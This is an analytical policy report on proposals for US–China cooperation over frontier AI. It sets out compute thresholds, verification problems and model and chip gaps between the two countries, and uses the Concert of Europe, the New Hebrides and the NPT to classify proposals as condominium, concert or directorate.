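# US–China AI Cooperation Proposals as Condominium, Concert or Directorate

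## Why the United States and China are asked to manage AI together

Governments, scholars, former officials and companies have published many proposals for the United States and China to manage advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together. Under some, the two governments would only warn each other of serious accidents, as they agreed to do in September 2026. Under others, they would run a laboratory jointly, or set limits that every other country would have to obey. The proposals differ in how much authority the two powers would have, and over whom. Three terms from diplomatic history describe the possibilities: a condominium, in which two powers hold authority jointly; a concert, in which several powers consult and act by consensus; and a directorate, in which a few powers decide for the rest.

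The usual argument for involving both states is that neither can contain the risks of AI alone. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach (2025) compared their position with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries but still worked to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and the spread of nuclear weapons. Very capable AI systems could contribute to a catastrophe by accident or in the hands of hostile groups, and neither government wants systems that act in ways their makers did not intend. Werbach also saw limits to this shared interest, because many dangerous uses of AI, such as attacks through unknown software flaws, have military or intelligence value, and neither state is likely to give up the ability to carry them out.

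### Frontier AI, compute and verification

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A rule that lists particular models goes out of date within months as newer models overtake them. Most proposals would therefore regulate something more stable, often compute.

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, which combine processors with fast memory and work by the thousand in data centres. Analysts measure compute by counting either the arithmetic operations used to train a model or the hardware that a company or country has. They usually count hardware in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

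A compute threshold is an amount of either kind above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold in about a month. Such a threshold is useful because a developer can work out before training whether the rule will apply, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, the same ability takes less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

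Verification means checking that another party is keeping its promise. Software is hard to check because anyone can copy it and hide the copy. Arms-control proposals focus on chips mainly because they are physical and need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Even so, counting chips from outside is difficult. The research group Epoch AI, whose *Geopolitics of AI* collects its data on the subject, estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Some of the evidence comes from customs records for 2024–25, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. A treaty limiting each side's chips would need a much more precise count, since the top of Epoch's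 range is more than five times the bottom.

### Who has the models and the chips

Epoch AI places the United States and China far ahead of every other country in AI development. The two are months apart in models and differ several-fold in chips.

The best Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. Their lag behind the best closed models is therefore a rough measure of China's lag behind the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached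 the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give a different gap. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, Simon Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that it ranked second, behind an American model, on another index from the same evaluation firm, Artificial Analysis. The same month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a larger gap on tests of hacking ability, with open-weight models lagging by six to seven months. In November 2026, the analyst Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gave the American laboratories an overall lead of six to nine months.

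The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on who picks the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about two months behind the best American ones on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months on its own set, which included unpublished tests that no developer could have prepared for. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished programming test. Newer Chinese models have since overtaken DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the eight-month figure is out of date, but published tests may still understate the gap. Three to nine months is a fair range for the lag between public models. Nobody outside the companies can say much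 about private models, and as Raschka noted, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they have not released.

The American lead is much harder to dispute in hardware. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese production is not about to close the gap. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

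Those shares leave about 18% of the compute for all other countries together, more than China's tenth. The proposals single out China because its companies use their share to train frontier models. Dror Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it at the frontier. A rule that both governments enforced on their own companies would therefore reach almost every current developer of frontier models.

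A rule for American companies alone would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. If American laboratories agreed to withhold such an ability, then on the figures above a Chinese laboratory might publish a model with the same ability within the year, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In a small example that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

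The same figures can support the opposite policy. Wang, who put the American advantage in compute at roughly seven to one, wants the United States to pull further ahead, and the Trump administration subtitled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". On this view, a government with such an advantage should use it rather than bargain it away. The imbalance would also make an agreement harder to negotiate. Beijing has little reason to accept a freeze on both sides' computing capacity, which would fix the seven-to-one ratio in place. A cap on only the very largest data centres would fall mainly on American companies, so Washington is unlikely to want one.

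### Four kinds of proposal

The proposals come from people with very different power to carry them out.

Government statements have the most authority, though some have more than others. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. A joint statement is a political promise that a later leader can drop. A readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting, is weaker still because the other side has not signed it. After Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), gave Xi's view that the two countries "should be partners and friends". The readout does not commit Washington to anything, but it is good evidence of what Beijing wanted the world to hear.

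Statements from unofficial dialogues come next. Diplomats classify dialogues by track. In Track I, or official diplomacy, participants speak for their governments. Track II brings together scholars, former officials and technical experts who speak only for themselves. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the outside experts, usually in a personal capacity, so that they can listen and try out ideas without committing anyone. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Werbach cites, are a Track II example in which leading scientists and academics from both countries discuss extreme risks from AI. A statement from such a meeting binds no government, but it shows what informed people on both sides could agree on, and officials may later borrow its wording.

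Arms-control proposals for AI borrow instruments such as limits, declarations and inspections from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Most come from scholars, research institutes and companies, and they have no force until governments adopt them. Compute thresholds and verification matter most in these proposals.

In a joint project, the two countries would build or study something together. The most ambitious proposals would create a common laboratory. More modest ones would have the countries share research or agree on methods of testing. Werbach, for example, suggests common standards for evaluating AI systems, and research into digital fingerprints that would show which model an attacker had used. Contracts and funding bind the institutions that join such a project, but either government can end it by withholding money, visas or export licences.

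Governments tend to sign short texts without penalties. Plans detailed enough to include thresholds and inspectors usually come from people who have no power to adopt them, so such a plan is poor evidence that the US or Chinese government wants joint control.

### The G2 label

The idea of a special partnership between the two countries, known as the G2 or Group of Two, is older than their diplomacy over AI. Didi Tang's Associated Press report *Trump’s seemingly offhand reference to a ‘G2’ hands status to China* (2025) traces it to the American economist C. Fred Bergsten. In 2005 he proposed that the two big economies should talk to each other because there would be no progress on international economic questions without them. Bergsten says he never meant the G2 to replace wider groupings such as the G7 or G20, and he told Tang that it was not a plan for the two powers to give other countries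 orders.

Many people understood the G2 idea to mean that China and the United States would manage world affairs between them, and the Chinese government was among those who objected. In May 2009, after a summit with the European Union in Prague, Premier Wen Jiabao called this notion baseless and wrong. That November, he told President Barack Obama in Beijing that China did not agree with the idea of a G2. He argued that China was still a developing country, that it did not form alliances, and that all countries should settle global questions together.

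Mira Rapp-Hooper, a former Biden administration official, remembers it differently. She told Tang that China embraced the term and that Washington came to discredit it because it implied making major decisions without America's allies. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes the status a G2 gives China from the responsibilities that come with it. A G2 treats China as the equal of the United States, which Beijing has long wanted, but it also makes China answerable for the world's problems and sets it above the developing countries whose side it claims to take.

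Trump revived the G2 label just before the Busan meeting, when he posted on Truth Social that "The G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" The next day, an Indian journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the two countries were forming such a group. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither adopted nor rejected the term. He said that the two could "jointly shoulder our responsibilities as major countries" and that China would keep working for a multipolar world. The Chinese scholar Zhao Minghao wrote more bluntly that the new G2 did not mean the two countries "co-ruling the world". An analyst in The Star's *‘Not enthusiastic’* (2025) said one reason for the caution was that India and Brazil would not accept the concept and China's ties with developing countries could suffer. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, judged Trump's version fragile because it has no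 institutions behind it and depends on the two leaders' personal relationship.

The label is of little use for sorting AI proposals because it has been taken to mean quite different arrangements. Bergsten meant regular talks. A nationalist Chinese blogger whom Tang quotes took Trump to mean a bipolar world in which Europe no longer matters, "let alone Japan or India". American allies feared deals at their expense. One can tell these arrangements apart only by asking how each would work.

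### Who decides, who enforces, and what becomes of third states

The most basic feature of a proposal is its decision rule, which sets out who must agree before something is allowed, forbidden or changed. Requiring both governments to approve every large training run gives each a veto over the other, while a promise only to exchange warnings lets each keep deciding for itself.

Many proposals don't specify who would enforce the rule or what would happen to a state or company that broke it. Without an agreed penalty, each side is left to judge the other and respond as it likes.

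The last consideration is how the arrangement affects third states, meaning all those outside it. They may be free to join on equal terms, free to ignore it, or under pressure to obey rules they did not help write. Some of them have leverage in AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centres, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Washington and Beijing could hardly control the chip supply unless the places that make chips cooperated or were coerced.

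## What condominium, concert and directorate mean

Scholars of international relations have used these words for decades without agreeing on what they mean. Many start with Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who wanted to explain how states keep some order among themselves without a government above them. "The Great Powers and International Order", a chapter of Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), describes six ways in which great powers contribute to that order. In their dealings with one another, they preserve the general balance of power, avoid or control crises, and limit wars. In their dealings with other states, they may act alone to dominate their own regions, agree with their rivals to respect one another's spheres of influence, or act jointly in what Bull called a "great power concert or condominium".

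An essay in E-International Relations notes that Bull thought great powers held their rank partly by right, not only through strength. He put concert and condominium under a single heading and referred readers to Carsten Holbraad's 1971 essay *Condominium and Concert* for a full analysis of the two terms. The pairing belongs to a Cold War debate over whether the United States and the Soviet Union would manage world affairs by themselves or share the task with other powers, as the European states had done after 1815.

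White (2014), in *Coral Bell and the Concert of Power*, found that Bull defined "concert" in two ways in the same book. In the narrower definition, the great powers agree to maintain a general balance of power, so none of them tries to dominate the rest. In the wider one, they agree "to join forces in promoting common policies" across the whole international system. White considers the wider definition a mistake. It describes something different, because great powers that promote common policies everywhere may be giving orders to other states as well as limiting themselves. It is useful to have a separate word, "directorate", for when they give orders.

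### Condominium in law

In a condominium, two powers jointly hold authority over one thing, and neither can act on it without the other. International lawyers use the word for territory under joint sovereignty. The best-known case is the New Hebrides, a group of South Pacific islands that Britain and France ruled together from 1906 until the islands became independent as Vanuatu in 1980.

British and French settlers both arrived in the New Hebrides in the nineteenth century, and neither government would let the other annex the islands. Under their 1906 convention, each kept jurisdiction over its own citizens and neither could control the islands separately. Each appointed a resident commissioner and ran its own police, while joint departments ran services such as the post and public works. A Joint Court heard land disputes. It had one British judge, one French judge and a president nominated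 by the King of Spain. Other foreigners had to choose whether British or French law would apply to them, and the islanders could not acquire either nationality.

Even the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu), the textbook condominium, was only partly joint. Britain and France shared authority over the islands as a whole, but each kept authority over its own citizens, so the islands had two national administrations and a joint one. The arrangement also made it hard to act in an emergency. A few weeks before independence, separatists took control of the island of Espiritu Santo. Britain was willing to use force against them, but France was not, and the troops they eventually sent left the rebels in place. Soldiers from Papua New Guinea ended the rebellion after independence, at the request of Vanuatu's new government.

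A condominium can also be joint in name only. Britain and Egypt held Sudan as a condominium from 1899 to 1956. Their agreement gave supreme civil and military command to a governor-general, whom Egypt's ruler appointed on Britain's recommendation and could not dismiss without Britain's consent. In practice, Britain governed Sudan. One country could likewise control a nominally joint US–Chinese AI laboratory, so anyone assessing a proposal for one would have reason to check who appoints the director.

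### The charge of US–Soviet condominium

In politics, people use "condominium" more loosely, usually as an accusation, to mean that two great powers are running the world, or part of it, without consulting anyone else.

Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of crises and the subject of White's essay, used "condominium" more carefully. In 1964 she wrote of a "shadow condominium" between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose basic function was to manage the central balance of power. It operated in crises, when the two acted together to keep the peace between them, at the expense of smaller states if necessary. Her early example was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. White adds that in a concert, "or one might say, a condominium pure and simple", the same willingness to make sacrifices for peace would shape relations all the time.

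White therefore treats the two words as near-synonyms, which hides an important difference. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow controlled nothing jointly. Each commanded its own missiles and gave way because it feared what the other might do. Cuba had good reason to complain, because Fidel Castro had no part in the bargain that removed the Soviet missiles from his island. But rivals who settle a crisis under threat of war are practising mutual deterrence, and the settlement gives neither a share in the other's decisions.

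The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty drew the same accusation with more justification. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, and in August 1967 they presented it with identical drafts. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, divides states into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but may not pass them on. Every other member gives up the right to acquire them and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear material. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

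China, then a new nuclear power, denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way to preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. France also refused to sign, and both countries stayed out until 1992. India never joined, and its governments have objected ever since to the rule that classifies states as nuclear or non-nuclear by the date of their first nuclear explosion.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not create a condominium. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, but it gave them no joint authority, and neither acquired any say over the other's arsenal. They also could not dictate the text. Their 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and they moved it into a binding article after Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed them. A state that disliked the result could refuse to join, and one that joined can withdraw on three months' notice.

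Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have unequal power to change and enforce its rules. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. If the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a member has broken its inspection agreement, the agency's board reports the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where the same five states have permanent seats and vetoes. The treaty is therefore best described as a bargain between two classes of states that all join by consent, in which the five nuclear-weapon states have some features of a directorate.

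The charge of condominium returned five years later, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on June 22, 1973. Both governments promised to avoid military confrontations and not to threaten or use force against each other or other countries where this might endanger peace. Article IV alarmed their allies because it required "urgent consultations" between the two governments whenever a risk of nuclear conflict appeared, including a risk arising from relations between countries that had not signed. French leaders in particular suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing to settle Europe's affairs between themselves.

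The text of the agreement gave them little basis for doing so. Each side promised to consult and to restrain itself, which falls well short of joint authority. The agreement created no joint body and no penalty, and it stated that obligations to allies remained as they were. A third state, Britain, even helped to write it. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated for Nixon, relied heavily on drafts by the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow.

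The war between Israel and its Arab neighbours tested the agreement four months later, in October. The two governments drafted a ceasefire resolution together and took it to the Security Council. When the fighting continued, Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire jointly, and warned that he might otherwise act alone. Nixon's government refused and put American forces around the world on higher alert. The Soviet proposal was close to a condominium over the conflict, but Washington treated it as a threat.

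### How the Concert of Europe worked

In a concert, several great powers keep their separate authority but consult regularly, act by consensus and restrain themselves. The model is the Concert of Europe, which Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia began after Napoleon's defeat and France joined in 1818.

The Concert of Europe had very few formal institutions. In November 1815 the four victors renewed their alliance against France and agreed, in Article 6, to hold further meetings about their common interests. An encyclopedia article, *Concert of Europe*, calls that clause "little more than a pious exhortation" and describes the Concert as a state of mind as much as an organisation. The powers held four congresses between 1818 and 1822, then met mostly in conferences of ambassadors. They did not vote. The American political scientist Robert Jervis writes in *From Balance to Concert* (1985)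 that they had pledged to discuss all major issues jointly, and that a change to the existing order counted as legitimate only when the great powers had agreed to it.

Such a rule gives each power a good deal of influence over the rest, but no legal veto. A state that lost patience could still act alone and take the consequences, or stay away from conferences. Britain's foreign secretary George Canning called conferences "useless if we are in agreement, dangerous if we are not", and Britain often stayed away because it suspected the others would use them to coerce a member or disguise their own ambitions.

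Self-restraint separates a concert from an ordinary balance of power. States in a balance hold back because others would stop them, whereas in the Concert, as Jervis puts it, "the states did not play the game as hard as they could", and they passed up chances to exploit one another's temporary weakness. They regularly negotiated jointly with outsiders such as Turkey, both to add pressure and to show each other that no partner was making a private deal. They also wrote self-denying clauses into their treaties. When Britain, France and Russia combined in 1827 to win autonomy for Greece from Turkey, each promised to seek no territory, no exclusive influence and no commercial advantage that other nations could not have equally.

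The Belgian crisis tested such promises. Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and the five powers met in London to decide its future. In February 1831 the Belgian congress elected a son of the French king, Louis-Philippe, as monarch. The other powers, above all Britain, would not tolerate a French prince in Brussels, so Louis-Philippe declined the throne on his son's behalf, giving up a real gain to keep the five in agreement.

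### Why concerts hold and why they decay

Jervis explains this behaviour with the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, although both do better when both cooperate than when both cheat. Let T be the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff when both cheat, and S the payoff for being cheated, so that T > R > P > S. Suppose that the players meet again and again, and that each will answer one betrayal by never cooperating again. In the standard analysis, if a player values each round at a fraction w of the one before it, cooperation pays as long as

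w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, w must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to hold. Suppose a terrible war convinces everybody that open rivalry is worth −5 instead of 1, and that being cheated is worse still. The minimum w then drops to 0.2. A government that values the next round 0.3 times as much as the current one would cheat in the first case and cooperate in the second.

The sums are only an illustration, but they fit Jervis's historical claim that concerts arise only after a major war against a state that tried to dominate the others. He counts three concerts: 1815 to 1854, with the strongest phase over by 1822; 1919 to 1920; and 1945 to 1946. He concedes that the last two may hardly have existed.

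The same reasoning suggests why concerts decay. As memories of the war fade and a new generation takes office, rivalry looks less frightening, so P gradually rises again. Fear of the defeated state, the main reason for staying together, also declines. Resentment builds because each government remembers its own concessions and overlooks its partners'. The European powers also disagreed about the Concert's purpose. Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to use it to suppress revolutions, which Britain and France feared much less. The system Jervis describes ended when Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea in 1854.

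Some scholars doubt that the Concert restrained anyone much. Lindley, reviewing the debate, describes a group of "Concert pessimists", among them Korina Kagan, who found a good deal of ordinary power politics in the handling of the Greek revolt. White reports a moral objection from the British scholar Martin Wight, who credited the Concert with unusually high standards of good faith but also described it as a system of private bargains at the expense of small powers. The Belgian settlement is consistent with both of Wight's observations. Louis-Philippe behaved well towards the other four powers in 1831, and the five powers then drew Belgium's borders in London and pressed terms on both the Belgians and the Dutch.

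For the United States and China, the most awkward part of Jervis's argument is the number of powers involved. The formula leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating while the other side cheats, because it assumes that each player trusts the other to start by cooperating. Governments have no such assurance, and fear of being cheated may decide whether they cooperate. In a group of five, a state that one partner exploits can expect help from the others, which Jervis calls a "safety net". Two great powers have no others to turn to, and he thinks this may have contributed to the quick collapse of cooperation after 1945. The superpowers also had less need of a concert because each could protect itself with nuclear weapons.

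Other writers are less strict. Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics*, objects that if concerts come only after great wars, nobody can build one to prevent a great war. He proposes an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model to compare with real cases. His ideal concert is an institution in which great powers recognise one another's status and try to accommodate their competing interests, to make war among themselves rarer and less severe. They go on competing, and war remains possible. His concert needs at least two members, who must communicate often but can use any procedure they accept as legitimate.

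Charles and Clifford Kupchan's *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991) describes a concert as a small group of major powers that meets regularly, decides by informal negotiation and consensus, and coordinates resistance to aggression. Members make no binding promise in advance to act. The Kupchans thought this more realistic than full collective security, under which every state undertakes to defend every other, and they wanted such a group to guide a wider European organisation after the Cold War.

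Jervis also provides evidence that two rivals can adopt some of a concert's practices without forming one. The strategic arms agreements of 1972 led Washington and Moscow to set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials confidentially discussed suspected violations. The suspected side sometimes stopped or changed what it was doing, and sometimes persuaded the other that the activity was allowed. A few analysts thought the Soviet Union used the commission to help it deceive, but most judged it one of the most useful results of the talks. It worked because each side could already see much of what the other was building, whereas far less of AI developers' work is visible.

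### Directorate

In a directorate, a small group of powers makes decisions for a larger group of states and enforces them. The Concert produced a clear example within five years of its founding.

In July 1820 a military revolt in Naples forced King Ferdinand to accept a constitution. The great powers met that autumn at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia, where Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a protocol on November 19. Under the protocol, a state would lose its place in the European alliance if a revolution changed its government in a way that threatened other states. If the danger was immediate, the three powers would bring the state back into the alliance "by peaceful means, or if need be, by arms". They invited Ferdinand to another congress at Laibach, and in March 1821 an Austrian army entered Naples and restored him to absolute rule.

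Three governments made the decision, Austria enforced it, and the Neapolitan parliament had no vote. Britain had sent only an observer to Troppau, and its foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, protested in a circular to British diplomats. He objected to the general principle, which would have given the great powers a standing right to police other states' constitutions, but he did not deny that Austria might have its own reasons to intervene in Italy.

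Two years earlier, at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the five powers had agreed to hold meetings on the affairs of other states only if those states invited them, and had recognised the right of those states to take part. The change from that promise to the Troppau Protocol was a change from concert to directorate, made by several of the same statesmen.

The United Nations Security Council is a directorate with a legal basis. Franklin Roosevelt had wanted four "policemen", the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, to keep the peace after the Second World War. The Charter of 1945 added France and gave all five permanent seats. The Council now has fifteen members. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, and under Article 25 all UN member states agree to carry out its decisions,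 whether or not they had a seat at the time.

The Council has used these powers to make general law. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required every state to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. Most governments had no vote on the resolution. The five permanent members could not pass it alone, since they needed four of the ten elected members to reach the required nine votes.

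Because of the veto, the Council cannot act against a permanent member or a close friend of one, and it does nothing when the five disagree on an important question. Smaller states foresaw these problems. At the founding conference in San Francisco, Australia led an attempt to narrow the veto, but the great powers made clear that there would be no organisation without it, and the smaller states gave way and signed.

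Minor powers' acceptance, however reluctant, is central to the legal scholar Gerry Simpson's idea of "legalised hegemony". In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, Simpson restates the definition from his 2004 book, in which a powerful elite of states has a superior status that minor powers recognise and that carries constitutional privileges, rights and duties. Members of the elite treat one another as rough equals. The Security Council fits this definition closely, but the Troppau Protocol fits it poorly because its three signatories claimed a right that Britain, itself a great power, refused to recognise. A directorate can operate without recognition, but it then has to rely on force or on control of something that other states need.

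"Directorate" has also been used as a complaint. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain and the United States settle the Western alliance's global strategy among themselves. People called the plan a NATO directorate, and the allies it left out disliked it for that reason.

### The usage adopted here

The rest of this report uses the above definitions of the three models. They are narrower than those in much of the literature, so a writer's own label may differ from the one used here. The table lists the main uses alongside the terms that replace them.

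| Who uses the term | Term | What it means there | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bull, in the wider sense | Concert | Great powers jointly promote common policies across the whole system | Directorate, where other states must comply |
| Bell, as White reports | Shadow condominium | Two rivals cooperate in crises, if necessary at small states' expense | Mutual deterrence, with some consultation |
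| Jervis | Concert | Great powers restrain themselves after a war against a would-be hegemon | Concert, but with no war required |
| The Kupchans | Concert | A small group of major powers coordinates resistance to aggression | Concert among the members; directorate where they coerce outsiders |
| Simpson | Legalised hegemony | An elite of states has privileges that other states recognise | Directorate with a legal basis, if the elite also takes decisions for others |
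| Critics of the 1973 agreement | Condominium | Two superpowers settle matters over their allies' heads | Consultation and parallel restraint |

Humphreys's minimum number of members is the practical one. Two great powers can form a concert if they consult regularly, decide by consensus and restrain themselves, though Jervis's doubts that such a pair would last still apply. Most recent proposals have more members. *The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021), for example, calls for a global concert. Its six members would include the United States, China and the European Union, according to World Politics Review's *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*.

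### Telling the models apart

The powers in a condominium pool their authority, while those in a concert keep theirs separate and coordinate how they use it. The difference is clearest when they quarrel. If Washington and Beijing each held one of the two keys needed to run a large data centre, a quarrel would leave the machines idle, just as the joint administration of the New Hebrides could not put down a rebellion on which its two halves disagreed. If they instead met every few months, agreed on a compute threshold for training, and each ordered its own companies to stay below it, either government could withdraw its order immediately after a quarrel. Pooled authority makes paralysis more likely but cheating harder, so a concert on AI would depend much more on verification than a condominium would.

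A concert's decisions bind its own members, while a directorate's decisions bind others. Agreement among the members does not distinguish the two, since Austria, Prussia and Russia fully agreed when they decided the fate of Naples. A group is also not a directorate merely because its decisions affect outsiders. If the United States and China both slowed down their AI companies, users in Brazil would get new models later, but nobody would have given Brazil an order. The two powers would be acting as a directorate if they told Brazil what it may build, or withheld chips until it complied.

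A condominium is an arrangement in which two powers share control of a thing, while a directorate involves power over other states. Critics use both words for great powers that behave high-handedly, so the terms are easy to confuse. Two governments could form a condominium by running a laboratory jointly, each with a veto, without asking anything of other states. The members of a directorate may not share control of anything. At Troppau, three powers agreed on the policy, but Austria alone commanded the army that carried it out.

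Since the models answer different questions, a single arrangement can fit two of them at once. Britain and France shared authority over the New Hebrides as equals, and together they ruled islanders who had not consented. The Security Council resembles a concert when its five permanent members look for a text that none of them will veto, and it acts as a directorate once the text binds the other members of the United Nations. A concert can also contain a smaller directorate. More than 200 states, cities and associations were represented at the Congress of Vienna, but Klinger's *200 Years After the Congress of Vienna* describes how the four strongest powers ran it behind closed doors. *The Legacy of the Wars for the International System* cites the French writer Dominique de Pradt, who concluded a few years after the congress that the hegemony of two "colossi", Britain and Russia, had replaced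 the balance among several European powers.

Control of a scarce technology can produce the same mixture without any treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on conditions for their sales. These talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The suppliers form something like a concert among themselves, because the group decides by consensus and each member still issues its own export licences. The group has been closer to a directorate for buyers. Its rules shut India out of most nuclear trade for years, until every member agreed to exempt it in 2008.

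## How to tell which model a proposal implies

Three questions are a more reliable guide to what a proposal would set up than its own label. Who must agree before something is allowed, forbidden or changed? What happens to a state or company that breaks the rule, and who imposes that consequence? What may states outside the arrangement do?

Identifying the model takes more than one answer. For example, if Washington and Beijing must both agree before anything happens, they could be running a condominium between themselves or a directorate over everyone else, and only the position of third states shows which. The table lists the answers that point to each of the three models and to four other arrangements.

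| Arrangement | Who decides | What happens to a violator | What third states may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condominium | Two powers together; neither can act alone | The joint body stops the activity, or one power withholds its consent | As they like, unless the two also claim authority over them |
| Concert | Each power for itself, on lines that all members have agreed | Members protest and apply pressure; each enforces the rule at home | As they like, though members may consult them |
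| Directorate | A few powers, for a wider set of states | The few punish it, or deny it something it needs | Obey or pay a price |
| Parallel restraint | Each state alone | No agreed penalty; the other state may drop its own promise | As they like |
| Consultation | Each state alone, after exchanging information | At most a complaint | As they like |
| Open regime | The members, under common rules | The members or their agency apply the agreed penalty | Join on the same terms, or stay out |
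| Mutual deterrence | Each state alone, in fear of the other | The rival retaliates | As they like, though a clash may hurt them |

### One rule, seven arrangements

Suppose a proposal bars companies from using more than 10^26 operations to train a model without approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes that figure, ten times the EU's threshold, as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed AI agreements and finds that four require an authority to approve training in advance. But the rule above doesn't specify who gives approval, and depending on who does, it could produce any of the seven arrangements.

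In a condominium, the two governments might open a licensing office with one American director and one Chinese director. A training run could start only after both had signed, so OpenAI would need a Chinese signature and Moonshot an American one. If a company started without permission, the office would order the data centre to cut the power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include a similar requirement for two signatures in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

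In a concert, each government alone would license its own companies. The two would meet every few months to agree on the threshold and on the safety tests companies must pass. If Washington licensed a run that Beijing thought unsafe, Beijing could object at the next meeting, but Washington could ignore the objection at the risk of ending the arrangement. A disagreement would therefore block the run in a condominium but not in a concert.

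Parallel restraint can look the same as a concert from outside, because under either one both governments might announce identical thresholds on the same day and enforce them equally well. The difference appears when one government wants to change its threshold. If Washington can raise its limit overnight without telling Beijing, the two are restraining themselves in parallel.

Someone will have to revise the compute threshold as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that legal thresholds have stayed fixed while the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If a proposal gives both governments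 a say over the first threshold but only one a say over revisions, the other has very little influence.

Under consultation, each government tells the other before a very large training run begins and listens to its response, but neither needs the other's approval. Drafters may still call this "approval", so readers can check whether a refusal would stop the run.

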